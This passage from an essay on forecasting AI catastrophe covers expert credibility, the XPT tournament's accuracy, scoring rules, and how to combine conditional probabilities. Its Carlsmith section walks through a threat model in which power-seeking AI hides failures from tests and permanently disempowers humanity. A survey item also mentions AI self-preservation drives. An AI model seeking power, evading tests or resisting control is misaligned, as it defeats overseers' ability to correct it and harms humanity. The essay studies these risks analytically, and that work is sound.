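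Some writers take a milder view of trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They say a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the opinions and the shape of the debate in the other field very seriously. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) calls for a more charitable attitude to trespassers and for better public education in telling correct information from false. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance.

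The AI risk debate supports Smith's view. Bostrom is a philosopher, and the debate would probably have started later if he had left the subject to computer scientists. Ballantyne could reply that Bostrom was free to investigate, as long as he wasn't too sure of the answer. Asking who is trespassing makes little sense on a question this broad, so Levy and Varley's condition seems the most useful here. It is that trespassers should know what the specialists think and be able to explain any disagreement with them.

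It is less obvious how a forecaster should adjust a probability that depends on fields outside her expertise. If an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and then realises that she has ignored epidemiology, she needs to find out what epidemiologists think. Until then, she should expect her estimate to change, but she has no reason to move it halfway to 50%.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

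Experts often can't fully explain their judgements but may still be right, and psychologists have worked out roughly when to believe them. Kahneman was known for exposing the errors of intuition and Klein for studying its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that one should ask how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. In practice, learning them takes repeated attempts and timely feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

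Some parts of the AI question come close to meeting these conditions. People who train AI models see how performance changes with more data and computing power, and they find out within months whether their guesses about the next model were right. A new method could break the pattern, but until then their hunches deserve some weight. Computer security specialists have plenty of attacks to learn from, although attackers and defenders keep changing their methods.

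Specialists in epidemics get much less feedback on the events that matter most. At the biorisk specialists' median estimate of 0.3% a year, a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths would happen about once every 330 years, which is too rare for anyone to learn the rate from experience. Political scientists can watch governments respond to accidents and new technologies, but there are few cases and the responses can take years. Anyone predicting an economic transformation as large as the industrial revolution has one earlier case to learn from, and anyone predicting that an AI system will kill a tenth of humanity has none.

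An engineer's unexplained feeling about next year's models is therefore some evidence, but their feeling about extinction is very little evidence unless an argument comes with it. Other people can check an argument step by step even when experience offers no feedback. How sure someone feels doesn't help, since Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of accuracy. Hinton seems to appreciate this. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes the difference between technological optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

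### What each group knows, and what it might want

Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work and which problems have proved hard to solve, but most of them have no special knowledge of epidemics, armies or legislation. People who think AI will never amount to much are unlikely to make it their career, and people who think it will kill everyone may refuse to work on it, so the profession probably has too few of both. Researchers also depend on AI for their grants and jobs, which gives them a reason to expect progress and to resist the idea that it is dangerous.

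Staff at the leading AI companies have more recent evidence than anyone else. They work with models that the public hasn't seen, and some know how much computing power their employer plans to use. They also have the most obvious conflict of interest. Karnofsky likened AI builders to solar-energy or oil companies forecasting climate change, but worry about the climate helps solar companies and hurts oil companies. An AI company is a bit like both, because investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to be dangerous, while governments may restrict it for the same reason. An outsider therefore can't infer from a company's conflict of interest whether its estimate is too high or too low.

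The builders' best reply is that they have evidence others lack. Karnofsky accepts that they have some of the relevant knowledge, and the comparison with energy companies may be unfair to them. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without asking an oil company, but they can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Builders also know their own goals. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal".

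Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses suggests how to treat AI company staff. A juror asks whether a witness was there and could see what happened, and company staff were there when their models were tested. They can report what a model did, preferably with records that outsiders can inspect. They have no such firsthand knowledge of whether a government would step in before such a model caused a catastrophe. A warning that could cost an employee money deserves more trust than one that helps the employer. Former employees can speak more freely, but those who resigned over safety were probably more worried than those who stayed.

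Safety researchers study how AI systems might come to pursue goals that nobody intended, and whether people could detect and stop them. They know the arguments about loss of control better than anyone. But most people probably enter the field because they already find those arguments convincing, so agreement within it is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks. Their funding also depends on others taking the danger seriously. Goldman warns that a research community may overstate its evidence to outsiders to improve its chances of funding. The warning also applies to researchers who build AI, who have far more money at stake.

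Economists know how new technologies spread and why a powerful invention may take a long time to raise output, but they have no special insight into what AI will be able to do. Karnofsky summarises one report that found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century and another that projected past growth forward and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Few economists have a direct financial stake in the answer, but many have built their careers on models of ordinary growth. Economists and technologists disagree about how far those models apply.

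Superforecasters are good at making vague questions precise, finding comparable past cases and changing their minds by the right amount. To forecast AI catastrophe well, those skills have to carry over to a new subject and a much longer period. Superforecasters may also expect too little change, because predicting no change is safest on many short-range questions. But they usually have less to gain from a particular answer than an AI company does, and they know that others will score their forecasts.

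### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

If people doubted AI risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, their doubts would count for less. Field (2025) tested this explanation with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and some 20 personal contacts, and recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

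Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Similarly, 58% knew no more than the name of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The people most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, so each side had gaps in its knowledge of the other's field.

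People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in answers.

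Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but his correlations would look the same if worried people were more likely to read about AI safety. Joining a fellowship or a circle of friends that cares about AI risk could also both teach someone the vocabulary and make them more worried. Nor is knowing a-subject's literature enough to make someone's predictions credible, since astrologers know more astrology than sceptics do. Even if reading the AI safety literature does persuade people, it might do so because the arguments are good or because those who keep reading are easily persuaded.

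The safety researchers alone may also have produced part of the correlation. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, but it seems only seven of them answered these questions, because all of their published averages are multiples of one seventh.

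Part of the survey could have shown whether reading warnings raises concern. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is very different from knowing a literature.

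Some answers don't fit the idea that sceptics merely lack information. Although few respondents knew the term instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation, which is much of what the term means. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so some people evidently believe both. The survey is a good reason to ask sceptics whether they know the main arguments, but not to assume that learning them would change their minds.

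### Giving each part to the right people

Someone has to combine the specialists' answers, and that person can't be an expert in every field. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a more attainable skill, interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk competently with specialists about their work without being able to do it. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. Goldman's weak sense of "expert" is similar. It covers people who know a field's evidence and the opinions of its leading researchers, whether or not their own conclusions are right.

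This is roughly what the person combining the forecasts needs. Specialists on both sides of a dispute can test for it by judging whether that person's summary describes their views fairly. Someone can pass this test and still pick the wrong side, so passing doesn't make their own forecast accurate.

For the running example, the parts might be divided up like this.

| Sub-question | Best-placed group | What would show competence |
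| --- | --- | --- |
| What will AI systems be able to do, and by when? | Machine learning researchers and company staff, with outside reviewers who have no stake in the companies | Dated forecasts of earlier models' abilities that turned out to be right |
| Could people lose control of such systems? | Safety researchers, working with machine learning researchers who doubt them | Correct predictions of how new models behave in tests, made before anyone runs the tests |
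| Could someone use AI to cause an epidemic or cripple infrastructure? | Biosecurity and computer security specialists, and engineers who run the infrastructure | Estimates that fit laboratory trials, exercises and recorded attacks |
| How quickly will companies and armed forces come to depend on AI? | Economists and military specialists | Good forecasts of how fast earlier technologies spread |
| Will governments act in time? | Political scientists, lawyers and former officials | Correct forecasts of particular laws, with dates |
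| Would a disaster kill a tenth of humanity? | Epidemiologists, and specialists in war and food supply | Models that reproduce the death tolls of past disasters they were not built to fit |
| What do the answers add up to? | Superforecasters, with people who can talk to several of the groups above | Good calibration, including on conditional questions, and summaries that the specialists accept |

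Readers can also use the table to break an existing estimate into parts. Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, is a safety researcher, so he is well placed to judge what AI systems can do and whether people could lose control of them. His estimate also depends on how governments would respond and whether anything could kill everyone, and his job gives him no special authority on either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he sees a 50% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that this would kill everyone, which makes 10% overall. Someone who trusts him about AI could accept the 50% and still ask epidemiologists and military specialists about the 20%. If they argued convincingly for 2%, the overall estimate would fall to 1%.

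## Checking forecasters against what happened

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were far off, and how much worse the superforecasters did depends on the scoring rule.

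### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which gives penalties of 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts.

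| Forecast | Brier score, gold | Log penalty, gold | Brier score, no gold | Log penalty, no gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 5% to sound sober would worsen the expected score to about 0.18, and saying 50% to sound modest would worsen it to 0.25.

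The two rules differ most when an event that a forecaster thought nearly impossible happens. Anyone who gave the Olympiad result a one-in-a-million chance would have a Brier score of almost exactly 1, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a log penalty of 13.8. Anyone who said 0% would have an infinite log penalty, which no later success could make up for. The log score also shows how far a result should shift a reader's trust. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the gap between the two groups' log penalties is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.32. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to one.

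Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that tells AI models to aim for resolution as well, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

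### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A post by the institute and Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The difference is too small to matter much.

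*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament, which had 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated and submitted their forecasts again. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the XPT's long-range questions are very close to the running example.

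*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting contest. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, such a prize would not motivate participants. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive arguments and good predictions of what other participants would say. The paper reports that neither side persuaded the other.

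The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. The institute now counts 172 questions in total, apparently because many of the original 59 asked about several dates. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

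| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise raised all the scores together. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to one if the results were independent. Because they aren't, the weight of the evidence is probably closer to that of a single question.

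It's also unclear how much the experts' figures reflect deep knowledge of AI. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists only five AI specialists for a question about AGI, alongside about 30 superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, dealt with only a small fraction of the participants but didn't notice any with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes his account, suggests that some of the "AI experts" may have barely encountered the arguments about extinction before.

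On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were closer on AI, where change was fast. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but this pattern makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight. They may just have shared the optimism of people who work on a technology.

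Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't fit the popular belief that superforecasters beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compare the two, and in the best of those, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. It also traces the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% to a comparison that used different methods to combine each group's forecasts.

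Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend continues. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change will also score perfectly on the running example every year until the change happens.

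The institute also found that the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy may still be relevant to long-run judgement, since thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which would weaken any correlation. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so the short-range questions were unlikely to distinguish them from everyone else.

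In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers hope this skill is an early sign of accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows yet whether it is. Someone with typical opinions will find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those opinions are right. A commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that some forecasters with excellent records elsewhere, including the Samotsvety team, think AI is more dangerous than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, picked partly by whose names came to mind.

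### Records on AI progress

AI researchers' own forecasts have been very good once and very bad once. In Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander grades two surveys by AI Impacts that asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Of the milestones that he could grade, they had put six too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. (They had been sure that AI would have mastered the video game Angry Birds.)

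The 2022 survey used the same questions and definition of an expert. Nine milestones were reached earlier than its respondents expected and none later, and eight of the nine came before their 90% range began. Some had already been reached before the survey. An AI beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted that this would happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

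Alexander suggests that many respondents used habitual numbers instead of really predicting dates. They gave easy-sounding tasks a few years, harder ones five or ten, and very hard ones about fifty, whatever year it was. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years, although six years had passed and AI had improved a great deal. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were lucky that their habitual numbers fit, and a reader in 2021 who trusted them for their excellent record would have been misled. A dozen correct answers about one technology over one period are much weaker evidence of skill than a dozen about unrelated things.

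*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

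Todd reports his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by December 2027. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected a result of that kind in about 2054.

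He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also misread how test scores rise. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon forecast far too low.

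Todd chose which forecasts to grade, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. Many of his examples also come from the same burst of progress. But his results agree with the XPT's, which came from questions set years in advance. He also credits forecasters, himself included, for expecting little effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve and still be about right on how soon those abilities will have wider effects.

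Some forecasts did predict faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress accelerates sharply, has so far unfolded at 70–90% of its predicted speed. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years away would take 27 to 34 months. Even so, the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario represented its writers' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast, so some delay was to be expected.

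AI company leaders were also too optimistic. Todd calls their error small and suggests reading their "six months" as anything from six to 18 months, a delay of a year at most. The same threefold error in a ten-year forecast would mean a delay of twenty years, but nobody has yet been able to check whether forecasts that long are off by as much.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a large enough record to compare its forecasts about AI with those on other subjects. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by a score of 1.25 over all the questions but only 0.88 on the 56 about AI, though the AI questions may just have been harder. The site's users have erred in both directions, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*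 found that when they were too optimistic about AI progress, they tended to be far too optimistic.

Sometimes we can detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, published in November 2024, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers to make predictions for 2027 and 2030 by giving ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. The group was therefore overconfident no matter what happens in 2027. Carlini saw the same pattern on every question, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad. The readers were volunteers from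 one website, and some may have misunderstood what a 90% range is, but on the programming question any of them could have guaranteed that their range contained the answer by giving 0% to 100%.

If forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe may also be too low. Someone who accepts the LEAP panel's views about danger but expects rapid progress would move from the panel's overall estimate of 2% to the 5% it gave for that case. That more than doubles the estimate but leaves most of the gap to Amodei's 25%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and the record on benchmarks and revenue is very little evidence about that.

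### AI systems as forecasters

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the AI forecasters that now match superforecasters on ForecastBench are usually ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. One such system read 16 websites within two minutes when Scott Alexander asked it about the future of the common cold. Developers can also test these systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. According to Hindustan Times, a company can then change a system's instructions and run the same questions again, which human forecasters can't do because they can't erase what they remember. The systems therefore get far more practice than people do, provided that the underlying model didn't learn the answers in training.

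According to the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), matching superforecasters here means only that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which can happen because two groups are equally good or because the test is too short to tell them apart. The newsletter's author, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares the recent results to exhibition matches. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved and that most of those covered very short periods. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and was still reporting a clear lead for them after the institute introduced a new scoring scale in March 2026, but its objection about short periods holds regardless of which group is ahead.

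AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had done so every year. That summer they had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Some experts see no problem to explain, and a single 5% event proves little, since about one in twenty should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although one unexpected acceleration could have caused several of them.

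FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, has found one possible cause. It had expert human forecasters examine 130 of the worst predictions by an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In some cases, the agent researched the question well and found the right precedent, but then chose a probability that contradicted its own analysis because the conclusion looked too extreme. Forecasters have a saying that "things don't happen", which is a good guide on most questions. On AI progress, it would produce the errors that Alexander describes. But FutureSearch examined only failures, and the same caution may have improved the agent's predictions on other questions.

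Humans may have been cautious for a similar reason. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters in 2022 thought AI's recent advances were another round of hype. That was a reasonable starting point after 75 years of exaggerated claims, but it made them slow to notice that the claims were no longer exaggerated.

AI forecasters can evidently be underconfident about a striking event and overconfident when they have to give a range. *QuantSightBench* tested several models on numerical predictions, and all of them gave ranges too narrow to contain the answer as often as they should. Neither error shows whether AIRO's 6%, which comes from four models, is too high or too low.

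### Can a record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a long record would not help us judge forecasts of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports them as they are, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. G therefore reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, 10,000 times too high.

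F is clearly the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G.

The numbers are so large because G differs from F on only 1% of questions, and on those by less than one percentage point. If G's lowest forecast is ε, G's average Brier score is worse than F's by ε³/3, which is about 0.0000003 when ε is 0.01. Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of scores across questions is about 0.1, so an average over N questions is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). That uncertainty shrinks to the size of the gap when N is around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Under the logarithmic score the gap is larger, about ε²/4, so N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

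Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions, because G might get luckier ones. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%, so the luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and one could discard all but the 1,000 or so about risks below 1%.

Collecting a forecaster's 1% predictions and counting how many come true is easier still. Suppose G says 1% on 1,000 unrelated questions, and the true chance is near one in a million each time. If G's forecasts were right, about ten of the events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Almost certainly none will happen, which will show that G exaggerates. Even 300 questions would be fairly convincing, because the chance of seeing no events if G were right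 would be about 5%. This test doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall score can hide this fault, but wrong that the fault is undetectable.

They also think that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty for calling something impossible is infinite if it then happens, so they argue that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report the higher end of their range. But the rule rewards reporting the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is 0.505%, about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one. The forecaster should believe that average and would bet at the same odds without a scoring rule, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

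The remaining part of their argument is the hardest to answer. The 1,000 questions have to resemble the one that matters, and nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction. Questions about reactor accidents, bank collapses and coups could show which forecasters say 1% too readily about those events. But someone might judge all of these perfectly and still have no idea how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. That record wouldn't persuade anyone to prepare for a landing.

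The XPT paid people to predict one another's forecasts, which avoids waiting until 2050 or 2100 to see what happens. Researchers have tested this method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But those forecasters had evidence that could lead them all towards the right answer. There is much less evidence about AI catastrophe, and now that the XPT's medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could do well by copying them.

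AI milestones are a more promising way to test forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted several correctly will probably do well on the next. They add that milestones can be easier than they sound. Metaculus users once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster could correctly predict the result of every exam without learning anything about whether people can keep control of the systems that pass them.

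The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the few AI specialists gave it 9%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has, but will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 0.99 to 0.91, if he hasn't.

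## Combining judgements from several fields into one estimate

Track records can help a forecaster decide whom to ask about each part of the question, but the forecaster still has to combine the answers into one number. The usual method is a chain of conditional probabilities. The forecaster splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. An economist can estimate one step and an epidemiologist another without either having to understand the whole chain.

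### Six steps to losing control

Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

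| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product | Relevant knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, economics of computing |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, machine learning |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and look attractive enough to use | 40% | 20.8% | AI safety, machine learning |
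| Some of them do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Politics, regulation, computer security |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Security, military studies, politics |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | Philosophy |

Carlsmith based the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He put the incentives at 80% because planning seems useful for much of the work people want AI to do, though collections of narrow systems might do that work instead. He found it harder to judge how difficult it is to build systems that don't seek power. Developers can't directly choose or inspect a neural network's goals, but training might remove the tendency fairly easily, and tests should catch many failures unless the system hides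 them.

He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before a trillion-dollar one, but also expected some developers to ignore them. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still far short of disempowering everyone, so he put the chance of going from that much damage to total disempowerment at only 40%. The final 95% is a judgement about whether a future that AI had taken from humanity could still be a good one, a question he hadn't thought about very much.

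The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. The increase would not have required a serious change of mind about any single step. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the product. When Carlsmith used low values for every step, the product was about 1%, and when he used high values, it was about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

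Neither figure answers the running example, because Carlsmith was forecasting disempowerment, not deaths, and left out deliberate misuse.

### How uncertainty grows along a chain

A shorter chain for the running example, with invented numbers, shows what happens to the uncertainty.

| Link, given the earlier ones | Estimate | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050 there are AI systems that could cause a catastrophe on this scale | 0.7 | 0.4–0.95 |
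| People lose control of them, or someone uses them for mass harm | 0.15 | 0.02–0.5 |
| At least 10% of humanity dies as a result | 0.2 | 0.03–0.6 |

The estimate is 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.021, or 2.1%. If every link is at the bottom of its range, the product is 0.024%. If every link is at the top, it is 28.5%, about 1,190 times as large.

A gap that wide makes sense only if the errors move together, as they would for a forecaster who is too gloomy about everything. If the errors are independent, an overestimate on one link will often offset an underestimate on another. Because the links multiply, the widths of their ranges are easiest to combine as logarithms of the ratio of top to bottom, which are 0.87, 3.22 and 3.00. If the errors move together, these widths add up to about 7.08, so the top of the combined range is about 1,190 times the bottom (e^7.08). If they are independent, the squares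 of the widths add, so the combined width is √(0.87² + 3.22² + 3.00²), or 4.48, and the top is roughly 90 times the bottom (e^4.48).

If each range has a 90% chance of containing the right value, and errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the narrower combined range runs from about 0.09% to 8%. It includes LEAP's 2% and AIRO's 6%, but not Amodei's 25%. Someone could get 25% from the same chain only by choosing a number near the top of every range. Real errors are probably partly correlated, since a person who overestimates how easily people will lose control of AI may also overestimate how many would die.

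The first link adds very little to the uncertainty, since its squared width is 0.75 out of a total of about 20, or less than 4%. If everyone knew whether such systems would exist by 2050, the factor of 90 would fall only to about 80. These ranges are invented, but the first link would matter little under most plausible alternatives, because a probability of 0.7 can't rise by even half, while one of 0.15 can be several times too high or too low. Much of the effort in AI forecasting has gone into dates, which may be the wrong link to focus on in the running example.

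### Why the mean and the median differ

Under the same assumptions, with independent errors, the product of the three-link chain has a median of about 0.8% and a mean of about 2.1%. The mean is higher because of a few combinations in which every link is high, which hardly affect the median. A forecaster who wants one number has to decide whether to report the median or the mean.

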